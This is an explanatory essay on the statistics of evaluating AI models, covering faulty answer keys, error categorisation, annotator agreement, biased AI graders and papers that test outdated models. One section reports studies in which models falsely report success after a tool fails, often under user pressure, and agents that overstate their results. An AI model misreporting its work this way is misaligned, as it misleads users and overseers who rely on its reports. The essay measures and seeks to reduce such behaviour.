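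The choice of questions counts as a source of uncertainty only if testers want to know how a model would perform beyond the questions in the test. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a test's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that might have been in it. Generalized accuracy has a wider interval, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A company that writes "our model is better at science" is making a claim about generalized accuracy and needs the wider interval.

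Keller and colleagues recommend a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. They applied it to 22 leading AI models and obtained narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but the method requires more assumptions. It can also distinguish inconsistent answers from uneven question difficulty. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, describes two tasks on which AI models averaged about 83%. On word problems about a table of penguins, the AI models mostly got the same questions right each time. On formal logic, they were more likely to get a question right in one run and wrong in the next, so repeated attempts would help more on that task.

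### When the answer key is wrong

All of this assumes that the answer key is correct. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the page for the corrected version of 12 June, reports a higher figure after human review, with errors in 42% of problems. Of the 350 problems, Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted these problems, so expertise alone evidently does not guarantee a correct answer key.

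If every one of these errors had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored 58% on the old version. Corrections raise the scores of models that had already answered correctly, so scores from before and after June are hard to compare. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on Tier 4 before the correction. OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra in September. The 60-point improvement is large, but if OpenAI used the corrected problems, some of it comes from the new answer key.

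Even a few wrong labels can make a measured error rate unreliable when the model is good. Suppose 5% of a test's labels are wrong and a model has a measured error rate of 6%. If the model never gives the same wrong answer as the key, the faulty labels account for five of the six points. The remaining point comes from the 95% of questions with correct labels, so the true error rate on those questions is 1%/0.95, or about 1.1%. If the model always reproduces the wrong labels, perhaps because the test was in its training data, all six points come from the correctly labelled questions, and the error rate on them is 6%/0.95, or about 6.3%. The measured 6% is compatible with any rate between these two, even before allowing for sampling error.

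The same faulty key, in which 5% of the labels are wrong, also hides differences between good models. Measured error rates of 6% and 5.5% look almost equal, but if neither model reproduces the wrong labels, the first makes twice as many real errors as the second. A measured rate well below 5% would be suspicious, because a model could reach it only by reproducing some of the wrong labels.

One way to find faulty labels is to look for questions where strong models agree with each other but not with the key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study of 12 models by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. On 69 of 5,406 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer and the key gave a different one. Yue and Vance could resolve 63 of these cases, and the key was wrong in all 63. One question asked what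 happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the key, both fall, but the models correctly answered that only net exports fall.

Unanimity misses many faulty keys, however. An earlier expert review had corrected 85 keys among the same questions, and the 12 models had unanimously disagreed with only 34 of them. Agreement also doesn't prove that a key is faulty. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a study of medical questions, examined cases where eight candidate answers to a question all agreed. These unanimous answers were wrong according to the key 13.4% of the time on one standard test and 79% of the time on a much harder one. Some of those keys may be faulty, but faulty keys can't explain a rate as high as 79%, so a person still has to examine each disputed question.

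A manual check can help separate a model's mistakes from faults in the answer key or grading. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), an audit of a test of medical calculations, examined 58 answers that were still marked wrong after a stronger model had retried the questions a weaker one had failed. The auditors attributed 29 to the model and 19 to the key or the grading, and could not decide about the other ten. By this count, the model was responsible for between half and two thirds of the apparent errors.

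Testers who check only the questions that models got "wrong" introduce a new selection effect. They will find correct answers that the key marks wrong, but never wrong answers that the key marks right, so the measured error rate can only go down. To guard against this, *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of 12 models on medical questions, mixed 552 questions that had caused trouble with 60 drawn at random from those that all 12 models had answered correctly. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, examined them all but could not see the models' answers or tell which group a question came from. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, then checked every objection.

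This audit rejected 125 answer keys. Removing those questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points but left the ranking almost unchanged. Faulty keys often distort a comparison of models less than an error rate, because they usually penalise all the models together. This doesn't help the insurer, which needs the error rate itself.

### Easy questions and real failures

Developers tend to abandon a benchmark once models score about 95%, assuming that the remaining errors are mostly bad labels. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on 15 older, mostly easy benchmarks. They gave several leading models random samples of the questions and inspected every question that any model got wrong. They corrected wrong labels, removed ambiguous or contradictory questions, and called the results "platinum"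 benchmarks, on which a reliable model should score 100%.

The assumption was partly right. Of 300 questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, they removed 26 and relabelled one. In one of the removed questions, a farmer with ten stalls divides some new cows among "the twenty stalls". The table gives the average number of errors per model before and after cleaning.

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Average errors before | Average errors after | Share due to the benchmark |
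|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 300, 273 | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 300, 274 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| TabFact (reading tables) | 200, 173 | 17.3 | 4.3 | 75% |
| Winograd WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 200, 195 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

On GSM8K about half the errors were real, and on Winograd nearly all of them were. Some had a clear pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up a division result that was already a whole number, for example answering 738 buses when 737 were enough. The researchers generated more problems of this kind and found that the model made the mistake 20% of the time when the correct answer was a prime number. On the original benchmarks, a reader could easily have dismissed such failures as bad labels.

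Those results describe models available in January 2025. Even then, the best one, OpenAI's o1 at high effort, made no errors on ten of the 15 benchmarks. By the rule of three, a perfect score is still compatible with an error rate of up to 3% on a sample of 100 questions, or about 1% on a sample of 273. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that their smaller tests can't distinguish a model that makes no errors from one that makes them 1% of the time.

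Newer reasoning models do better on simple tasks, though the evidence comes from a different test. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) uses problems in which a model reads a list of equalities between variables and decides whether two given variables must be equal. A program generates the problems, so the labels should be reliable. On large problems, Gemini 3 Flash without extended reasoning had an error rate of about 22%. For the best reasoning models, the rate was around 0.01% when the answer took few steps and rose with the number of steps, but stayed below 1%. A low rate on short problems therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate on long ones.

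### Cost, leaks and ageing

Measuring an error rate precisely is expensive when the tasks are hard. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many tasks. At FrontierMath Erdős's limit of $300 per attempt, 1,000 tasks could cost $300,000, and expert referees add to the cost where no program can check the answers. There are also too few suitable problems, since Bloom's whole catalogue had only 652 open ones. Wide intervals are therefore unavoidable in research mathematics for now. The insurer is in a much better position because its staff have already decided thousands of past claims, although it should have someone recheck a sample of those decisions.

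A more serious objection is that public tests leak into the training data of later models, and that over time they become too easy or stop resembling the work they once represented. For example, a random sample of last year's insurance claims provides little information about a new type of policy.

One solution is to keep the tasks secret. In July 2026 NIST started a programme that tests models on data their developers have never seen, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). The programme began with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Epoch AI keeps all but 12 of FrontierMath's problems private, though OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to many of them.

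This partial access allows a check for leaks. Before the correction, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those and 42% of the rest, as one would expect if the solutions had leaked into its training. But on Tier 4, the model solved 25% of the 28 problems OpenAI had and 55% of the 20 OpenAI did not have. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the check neither establishes a leak nor rules out a moderate one.

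Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Thousands of people have used GSM8K and could notice a contradiction about stalls, but outsiders could not inspect most of FrontierMath, which may be one reason so many errors survived until 2026. Private tests therefore need independent auditors. In October Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart (2026) describes in *The Epoch Brief* as an initiative to provide consistent information on benchmark quality.

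The other approach is to write new tasks for each round and publish the old ones, as First Proof does. Only tasks that no longer count can then end up in later models' training data, and anyone can check the answers once a round is over. However, a higher score may only mean that the new tasks are easier. If an older model's developer still offers it, testers can run it on the new tasks as well, which gives them a paired comparison.

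## Finding where a model fails by sorting and counting its errors

If an insurer finds that a model gets 10% of its storm claims wrong, it knows how many mistakes to expect, but not which claims its staff should check by hand or what the model's developer should fix. To find out, someone has to read the outputs, decide what went wrong in each, and count how often each kind of error occurs.

### Reading and sorting the outputs

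The outputs should come from a random sample that includes successes, because some right answers rest on bad reasoning, and a reader who opens only the failures will miss these. Successes also serve as a comparison group. If the model misquotes the policy in 40% of the claims it gets wrong, the misquoting looks like the cause, but much less so if the rate is the same in the claims it gets right.

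A simple random sample wastes effort when errors are rare, since 100 outputs from this model would contain only about ten errors. After a test of 1,000 claims, the insurer could instead read all 100 wrong answers and a random 100 of the 900 right ones. Each right answer in the sample then represents nine, so if five of them rest on faulty reasoning, an estimated 45 of the 900 do.

For each faulty output, the reader marks the first wrong step. A model that misreads the date of a storm may then apply the wrong policy, deductible and price list. Counting these as four separate errors would suggest that the model has trouble with price lists, even though the last three errors all came from the misread date.

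The next step is to sort the errors into categories. A sensible way is to split them at random into two halves, read the first half without a fixed scheme, and define the kinds of error that turn up. Annotators then apply these definitions, unchanged, to the second half. It is easy to invent categories that fit errors one has already read, so the second half tests whether they also fit new ones. If a third of it ends up under "other", the definitions need more work.

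Two people should label the second half separately. How often they agree can be misleading when one category dominates. Suppose there are only two categories and both annotators put 80% of the errors in the larger one. They would agree on 68% of the errors (0.8² + 0.2²) even if they assigned the labels at random. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

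where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If these annotators agreed on 80% of the errors, which sounds respectable, kappa would be only 0.38.

Each category's share also needs a confidence interval. If 12 of 40 errors are misread dates, the share is 30%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 18% to 45%. With so few errors, the insurer shouldn't conclude much from one category being slightly larger than another.

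### Error rates by type of task

A category's share of the errors is different from its error rate, and people easily confuse them. Suppose the model makes its 100 errors on these 1,000 claims:

| Type of claim | Claims | Errors | Error rate | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two storms hit the same house | 50 | 30 | 60% | 30% |
| Roof damage from one storm | 700 | 42 | 6% | 42% |
| Everything else | 250 | 28 | 11% | 28% |
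| All claims | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100% |

Roof damage accounts for the most errors only because most claims are about roofs. The model is weakest on two-storm claims, where it gets 30 of 50 wrong (60%), compared with 70 of the other 950 (7%). With so few two-storm claims, the interval around the 60% is wide (46% to 72%), but even its lower end is far above 7%. If the insurer's staff handled the two-storm claims themselves, they would take on 5% of all claims and avoid 30% of the model's errors.

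The overall error rate of 10% would also be a poor forecast for a year with more double storms. If two-storm claims rose from 5% to 20% of the total and the model stayed the same, its error rate would rise to about 18%.

The two-storm pattern is too strong to be luck, but many patterns found this way are weaker. If the insurer sorts its claims into 40 types with 15 claims each, and the model's true error rate is 10% on every type, then each type has about a 5.6% chance of showing four or more errors, a rate of at least 27%. On average, about two of the 40 types will look this bad, and there is about a 90% chance that at least one will. Someone who thinks about that type for a few minutes will usually come up with a convincing reason for the apparent weakness.

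A suspected weakness therefore needs to be tested on a fresh sample. The insurer could draw 60 new claims of the suspect type. A true error rate of 10% would produce about six errors, and a rate of 27% about 16. The new estimate will usually be lower than the old one even if the weakness is real, because the insurer picked this type for its high error count. For the same reason, when a developer publishes the best of many scores, that score is usually too high.

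### Locating the first error

Researchers usually study first errors by having experts mark them in many solutions, then testing whether a model can find them. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *ProcessBench* with 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, and annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics marked the errors.

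In one problem, a model has to find a whole number *n* between 0 and 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. It correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then claims that cos 208° equals cos(180° − 208°), which gets the sign wrong. Its next step, that cos(−28°) = cos 28°, is true, but the solution is still wrong. (The right answer is 152.) Zheng and colleagues marked only the earliest error because it is hard to say whether a later step is right when it correctly handles a wrong number.

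Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added a fourth and then a fifth, until three gave the same answer. They discarded the solution if that never happened, which removed about 30% of the solutions. On the hardest set of problems, the first three annotators all agreed on 80% of the solutions that ended up marked correct, but on only 48% of those that ended up marked faulty. Even experts with a reference solution often disagree about where an argument goes wrong. Discarding the unresolved cases makes the labels more trustworthy but the test easier than real checking, where someone has to decide those cases too.

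The annotations also show that analyzing only wrong answers would miss many errors. Of 1,700 solutions with the right final answer, 521 (31%) contained a wrong step. The proportion rose with difficulty, from 3.5% on school problems to 52% on the hardest set. The models that wrote these solutions are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but solutions with right answers are still worth reading because they can contain wrong steps.

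Models have become much better at finding the first mistake in a solution. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) uses an older test of this skill with five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. Conventional language models did badly. Reasoning models did better than conventional models of similar or even larger size, and came close to the maximum score on some of the puzzles.

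First errors are harder to define for agents, which search the web, edit files and talk to customers. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 runs by five models on 200 tasks, and annotators labelled all 8,509 steps. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, −1 if it is wrong or harmful, and 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, such as following a valid link that returns an error page. An agent in an unfamiliar system has to try things out, so counting every dead end as a mistake would be unfair.

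Two annotators labelled each run separately. They agreed on 89.1% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.767, which implies that they would have agreed on about 53% by chance. This agreement is good, but the figures are probably a little too high because both annotators could see labels suggested by three AI models, and people who read the same suggestions tend to agree more.

Fan and colleagues found that the first error in question answering is often a reasoning or format mistake at the start of the run, while in tasks that rely heavily on tools it tends to come later, when the agent breaks a rule it is supposed to follow. A developer would need different remedies for these two kinds of error.

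Their data also show why the share of correct steps is a poor measure of an agent. The smallest of the five models had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it stopped early on difficult tasks and had less time to make mistakes.

Fan and colleagues' conclusion that runs fail through an accumulation of local mistakes, and not because of one error, seems doubtful. They infer this from the share of wrong steps in failed runs, which was between 32% and 65% depending on the source of the tasks. But their labelling rules also give −1 to every later step that depends on an uncorrected mistake, so one early error can leave most of a run's steps labelled −1. Counting only the errors that don't follow from an earlier one would show which explanation is right.

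### Changing one feature at a time

The two-storm claims might be difficult because of the second storm or because they come with longer files. When these features occur together, counting errors is not enough to tell which one is responsible. The tester can find out through controlled variation, which means changing one feature of a task, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the error disappears.

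The insurer could take the 30 two-storm claims that the model got wrong, replace the second storm in each file with irrelevant text of the same length, and run them again. It should also rerun the 30 original files, because some of the failures were bad luck and the model will get some of those claims right on a second try even if nothing changes. If the model gets 24 of the edited claims right and eight of the unedited ones, the second storm probably causes much of the difficulty. If it gets 24 right in both cases, removing the storm made no visible difference.

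*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) uses this method to test the popular explanation that small models fail at reasoning mainly because the chain of steps gets too long. Sixteen open-weight models worked through logic chains of increasing length. In the first phase, the problems contained no distracting facts or contradictions, so length was the only source of difficulty. All five instruction-tuned models without extended reasoning still got everything right at the longest length tested, 128. Accuracy fell for only some of the reasoning models, and mainly at that length. One reasoning model, gpt-oss:20b, kept a perfect score after the researchers excluded two trials that hit the output limit. Length alone is therefore a weak explanation for these models' failures, at least on chains this simple.

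### Data science and arguments that can be overturned

*DSAEval* (2026) includes both a comparison across task types and a controlled variation. Its developers, at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, gave 13 models 641 data science problems drawn from 285 datasets. GPT-5 and Grok-4 wrote the questions and reference answers from existing notebooks and textbooks, and human experts helped select the final set. AI judges then scored each model's reasoning (30% of the total), code (30%) and final result (40%).

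The developers also sorted 8,308 imperfect runs by cause. If each of the thirteen models ran once on each of the 641 problems, there were 8,333 runs, and all but 25 were "imperfect". The word presumably covers any run that lost even a fraction of a point. Such a breakdown may help developers who want to polish a good model, but it mixes minor flaws with outright failures. Setting a threshold first, such as whether a client would have to redo the work, would better show what goes seriously wrong.

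The best models scored about 8.3, apparently out of ten, on data analysis and business analytics, which mostly involve tables. They did much worse on computer vision and language processing, and also had trouble with clustering, which means finding groups in unlabelled data.

One possible reason for the weakness in computer vision is that many agents can't see the plots their own code produces. To test this, the developers ran three models with and without access to images. Access raised the average score in all 12 comparisons (three models in four categories), though only two of the 90% intervals were clearly above zero. Computer vision scores rose by 0.35 to 0.46 points, but data analysis scores rose too. The gap between the two domains, about 1.4 points on average, shrank by only 6% to 19%, so most of the weakness in computer vision must have another cause.

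These models date from 2025 and early 2026. In *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a justified conclusion. For example, a doctor may diagnose flu and then change her mind after a blood test. The benchmark has 12 types of task, such as finding why an argument fails or adding a counter-argument that defeats it. A program generates the problems and calculates the consequences of each answer. The 1,440 fixed problems are divided equally among all combinations of task type, level and rule for weighing arguments.

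This balanced design makes weaknesses easy to find. Qwen3.5 27B, for example, solved 39% of the problems completely. It solved 50% when the rule was to compare the last uncertain step of two conflicting arguments, but only 28% when the rule was to compare their weakest parts. Each figure comes from 720 problems, so chance can't explain the gap. Gemma 4 31B had a similar gap, solving 37% under the first rule and 17% under the second. The weakest-part rule requires a model to examine the whole argument, which may be why it is harder.

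Qwen3.5 27B's success rate also fell from 59% on the first five levels to 26% on the last five. The cause of this drop is less clear, because the higher levels can have longer derivations, more branches, more distractors and more interacting arguments. An experiment would have to vary these separately to show which ones matter.

Deveci and colleagues also separate format errors from reasoning errors. Without this separation, a benchmark that requires highly structured answers can make a model look worse at reasoning than it is, because a program may reject a correct conclusion over a misplaced symbol. In their training experiment, practice on newly generated problems raised a small model's success rate from 20.4% to 53.3%, but some of the gain could have come from learning the required format. The improvement carried over to only some of 13 other benchmarks, which suggests that the model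 did not simply become better at reasoning in general.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on work its staff do regularly. In October 2026, according to Stewart, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that graders used the same standards as for an employee's work. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because the requirements they met may have been the easier ones. An employee who handed in any of these outputs would have had to revise it or start again.

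The following month, Hong (2026) reported results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Again, none of the six reached the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor's work in analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index, an average that doesn't show their large difference on this kind of work.

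The failures in the research tasks were similar. Models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt, struggled to pick out the most important findings, and preferred their own output to better work by humans. In October, the models had done better on clearly defined tasks such as coding, and worse on tasks that required judgement or learning a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

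The most instructive failure was a bad error analysis by GPT-6 Astra. It had to run a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these runs as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the final report might well have believed that finding.

Epoch AI's selection of tasks also affected the result. Before the October results, it removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Dropping a solved task is reasonable if the aim is to track what models still can't do, but models will keep failing a test that drops each task once they can do it. With the chart task included, the October result would presumably have been one success instead of none.

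Eleven tasks are also too few to reliably estimate how common each kind of failure is. A larger test, AA-Briefcase by Artificial Analysis, had broadly similar results. It has 91 tasks from four simulated projects that each last several weeks and together involve thousands of files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, weaker models overlook relevant files or produce unusable results. Stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that require combining several sources. Claude Fable 5, the top model at the time, fully solved only 3% of the tasks.

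If the kinds of error change as models improve, an error analysis of last year's model may be a poor guide to this year's. For example, a company that trained its staff to look for missing files would overlook a better model's subtler omissions. In a real project, a mistake in the first week could also spoil the second week's work. AA-Briefcase does not capture errors that carry over in this way, because models do each task in a separate run without their earlier work.

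### Reporting success after a failure

A failure does more damage if the model reports that it succeeded. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, studied such false reports separately from the failures themselves. They wrote 100 scenarios in which a tool has already failed: a web page didn't load, an attachment is missing, a program crashed, the system denied access, or the data are out of date. The model sees the user's request and the failed result and has to reply. For example, if the test program crashed and the model claims that the tests passed, that counts as a false success.

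Six models answered each scenario twice under each of three sets of instructions, and people scored all 3,600 responses. The baseline instruction asked only for an accurate and helpful reply. The second also told the model not to claim anything it had not observed. The third required the model to fill in four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. The table gives the rate of false success.

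| Model | Baseline | Told not to make unsupported claims | Four required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Ministral 8B 3.0 | 29.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
| All six | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |

The baseline rate of 22.8% depends heavily on the mix of scenarios. In a fifth of them, the user simply makes the request. In the rest, the user applies pressure by adding urgency, hinting at the expected answer, demanding a choice between options, or pushing the model to hide the failure. For the first three models that Zhu and colleagues tested (Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron and GPT-5.6 Terra), the baseline rate was 85% when the user forced a choice and close to zero when the request was neutral, urgent or hinted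 at the expected answer.

Those three models gave 171 false successes in 600 baseline responses. The forced-choice scenarios produced 102 of them, and nearly all the rest must have come from the scenarios about hiding the failure. The overall rate depends on the mix of scenarios, and would have been near zero with only neutral requests and very high with only forced choices. A company can use the results only if it knows how often its own users put this sort of pressure on a model.

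The results also don't prove that the pressure causes the false reports, because each kind of pressure came with different scenarios. Testing that would require writing every scenario in all five versions. The comparison between instructions is much stronger, because each model received the same scenarios under all three. Requiring the four fields lowered the overall rate by about 22 points (95% interval 16 to 28, allowing for repeated answers to the same scenario). The share of useful responses rose from 75% to 99%, so the models did not avoid false claims simply by refusing to help. We don't know which of the four fields lowered the rate, or whether the format would make models too cautious when a tool has worked.

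The scoring also has a weakness. Zhu and colleagues do not report a second annotator, so there is no kappa to measure agreement between annotators, and some cases are debatable. For example, guessing because the user insists on an answer seems a milder fault than reporting that a crashed test passed.

False claims also occur in longer projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that method's improvement, but according to the article's subtitle, AI "will claim otherwise". A model's own summary is therefore a poor basis for counting errors in this kind of work.

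### Misleading reasoning and unreliable graders

Marking the first wrong step assumes that the model relied on the steps it wrote down. But a model can take its answer from a cue in the question and still write a plausible derivation, in which case the derivation will not contain the cause of a mistake.

Controlled variation can also help show which steps in a model's reasoning matter. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* alters a model's reasoning partway through in one of seven ways, such as rewording it or inserting a wrong step, and then lets the same model continue. If changing a step changes the answer, the step probably mattered. If the answer stays the same, the model may have corrected for the change, or the step may never have mattered.

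Even when the written steps are genuine, a checker can identify the wrong one as the error. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that the first step a checker rejects may only be where an earlier error becomes visible. For example, a model might assume early on that a damaged roof was new. This looks harmless until the model proposes paying more than the roof was worth. A checker that goes through the steps in order might accept the assumption and reject the payment, and the analysis would then record a calculation error instead of a false assumption.

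Checkers also mark correct steps as wrong. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a system that marked 18 consecutive steps as wrong because they depended on a statement it had rejected. The statement, that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers, is true, but the system had looked up a related claim and mistaken it for a refutation. Counting each step separately would give 18 errors in a passage where the model may have made none. If the errors are traced to the rejected statement, a person has only that statement to check.

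Few testers can afford to pay people to read thousands of outputs, so AI models do much of the grading. They still make many mistakes when grading agents' work. The best of the 20 models Fan and colleagues tested labelled 81.6% of steps correctly and correctly identified the first error in 65.8% of runs. The models tended to label too many steps as correct, and often confused harmless exploration with errors. By comparison, when Deveci and colleagues rescored ArgGYM with a second, separately written program, no overall score changed by more than 0.1 points. AI graders are most useful when no such program exists, but their mistakes are also hardest to detect in those cases.

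If a grader's mistakes are known, it is possible to correct for them on average. Suppose it flags a share *s* of the real errors and a share *f* of the correct answers. If the true error rate is *e*, the grader will report a rate of *r* = *se* + *f*(1 − *e*), and solving for *e* gives

*e* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

A grader that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers will report 12.5% when the true rate is 10%.

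The correction fails if the grader does worse on some types of task than on others. Suppose the model's true error rate is 10% on both short and long claims, but the grader wrongly flags 5% of the correct answers on short claims and 20% of those on long claims. It will report error rates of 12.5% and 26%, and the insurer will conclude that its model has trouble with long claims. A fresh sample won't reveal the mistake if the same grader marks it. Someone at the insurer has to grade a random sample of each type by hand, including answers the AI grader accepted, and estimate *s* and *f* separately for each type.

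## Selected failures, and when one example is enough

Critics of AI can also mislead people with selected examples. Absurd chatbot answers spread online, while ordinary ones attract no attention. Suppose a chatbot answers ten million questions a day and gets one in 100,000 ridiculously wrong. Its users will see about 100 ridiculous answers a day, and the funniest may reach millions of people. If a better model halves that rate while the number of questions doubles, users will still see about 100 a day. Embarrassing screenshots can therefore keep appearing just as often while the model improves rapidly.

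A test can also consist of selected failures. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and a developer builds a benchmark from the 100 or so that it gets wrong. The model scores zero on this benchmark by construction. If the developer asked the same 100 questions again, the model would get about 90 right, and so would an equally good rival. If the model had instead failed because the questions were too hard for it, it would fail again, but the zero still wouldn't measure how often it fails on unfiltered questions.

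### Old models and broad conclusions

A failure can also mislead when researchers test a weak or outdated model and then draw a conclusion about AI in general. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how common this is in academic research. The figures here come from the September revision of the study, which was first posted in May 2026.

The researchers searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers, for work on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. Of the 112,303 papers they found, 18,574 met their criteria, which included testing a named model and reporting a numerical result. They used an AI model to extract details from the titles and abstracts and, where possible, from the full text (4,766 papers). They coded a sample by hand to check the extraction.

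Each paper's lag was measured on Epoch AI's index, on which GPT-5 scores 150, by subtracting the score of the strongest model in the paper from the score of the best model available to the public at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it grew by about four points a year.

The direction of this result is much more certain than its size. Only 18% of the full texts gave the date of the test, so for the other papers Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed the test took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raised the median gap to 14.8 points, and assuming a year lowered it to 3.8. For the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, the median gap was 3.5 points. These papers may be unusual, since medical researchers state the date far more often than coding researchers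 do. But a typical gap of 3.5 points would support a much milder criticism of the literature than one of 10.45.

The study also looked at 4,014 papers that tested one model when a stronger one from the same family, released within 90 days of it, was available. The median gap between the two models was 12.6 points. The study acknowledges that this gap had to be positive, because papers were included only if a stronger sibling existed. Almost two thirds of the comparisons were between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which only just met the 90-day limit. With OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4, the pair would have missed the limit by a day, and the median would have been 8.5 points.

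The evidence on missing details is easier to interpret. The table gives the share of papers that reported each detail, counting only papers to which it applied.

| Detail | Where | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | Full text | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off | Full text | 21.2% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off | Abstract | 2.2% |
| Date of the test | Full text | 18.4% |
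| Use of tools | Full text | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | Full text | 1.2% |

These settings can change a score greatly, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Even so, an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general, and the odds of this rose by about 23% a year. Gringras and Salahshoor describe a hypothetical study that tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search. Its abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper then reports that AI fails at clinical diagnosis.

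Gringras and Salahshoor found no evidence that papers with negative conclusions tested weaker models, although they had predicted it. Papers that praise AI seem to lag about as far behind as papers that criticise it, with an estimated difference of −0.29 points (95% interval from −0.79 to 0.20).

The most quotable number in *Frontier Lag*, a score of 9.9%, is an illustration and should not be cited as a measurement. Gringras and Salahshoor start with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. They imagine nine downgrades, such as a weaker model, a simpler harness and no tools. They estimate the fraction of the score that would remain after each one and multiply the fractions. The product is about 12%, which lowers the score to 9.9%.

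Three of the nine fractions come from measured results on that benchmark, but in all three the model changed along with the setting. The researchers interpolated the other six from the nearest public comparisons. Multiplying the fractions assumes that the downgrades act independently, although a longer reasoning budget might partly make up for a poor harness. The calculation shows how small handicaps can compound, but it isn't evidence that academic papers understate AI's abilities eightfold. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the papers' tests with better models, so they don't know how many of the conclusions would change.

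### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Probably the most famous reported failure of reasoning models comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. The paper used four puzzles that could be made larger step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of *n* disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers, taking pairs of people across a river, and rearranging blocks. The researchers analysed 25 attempts per model at each size, and a simulator checked every move.

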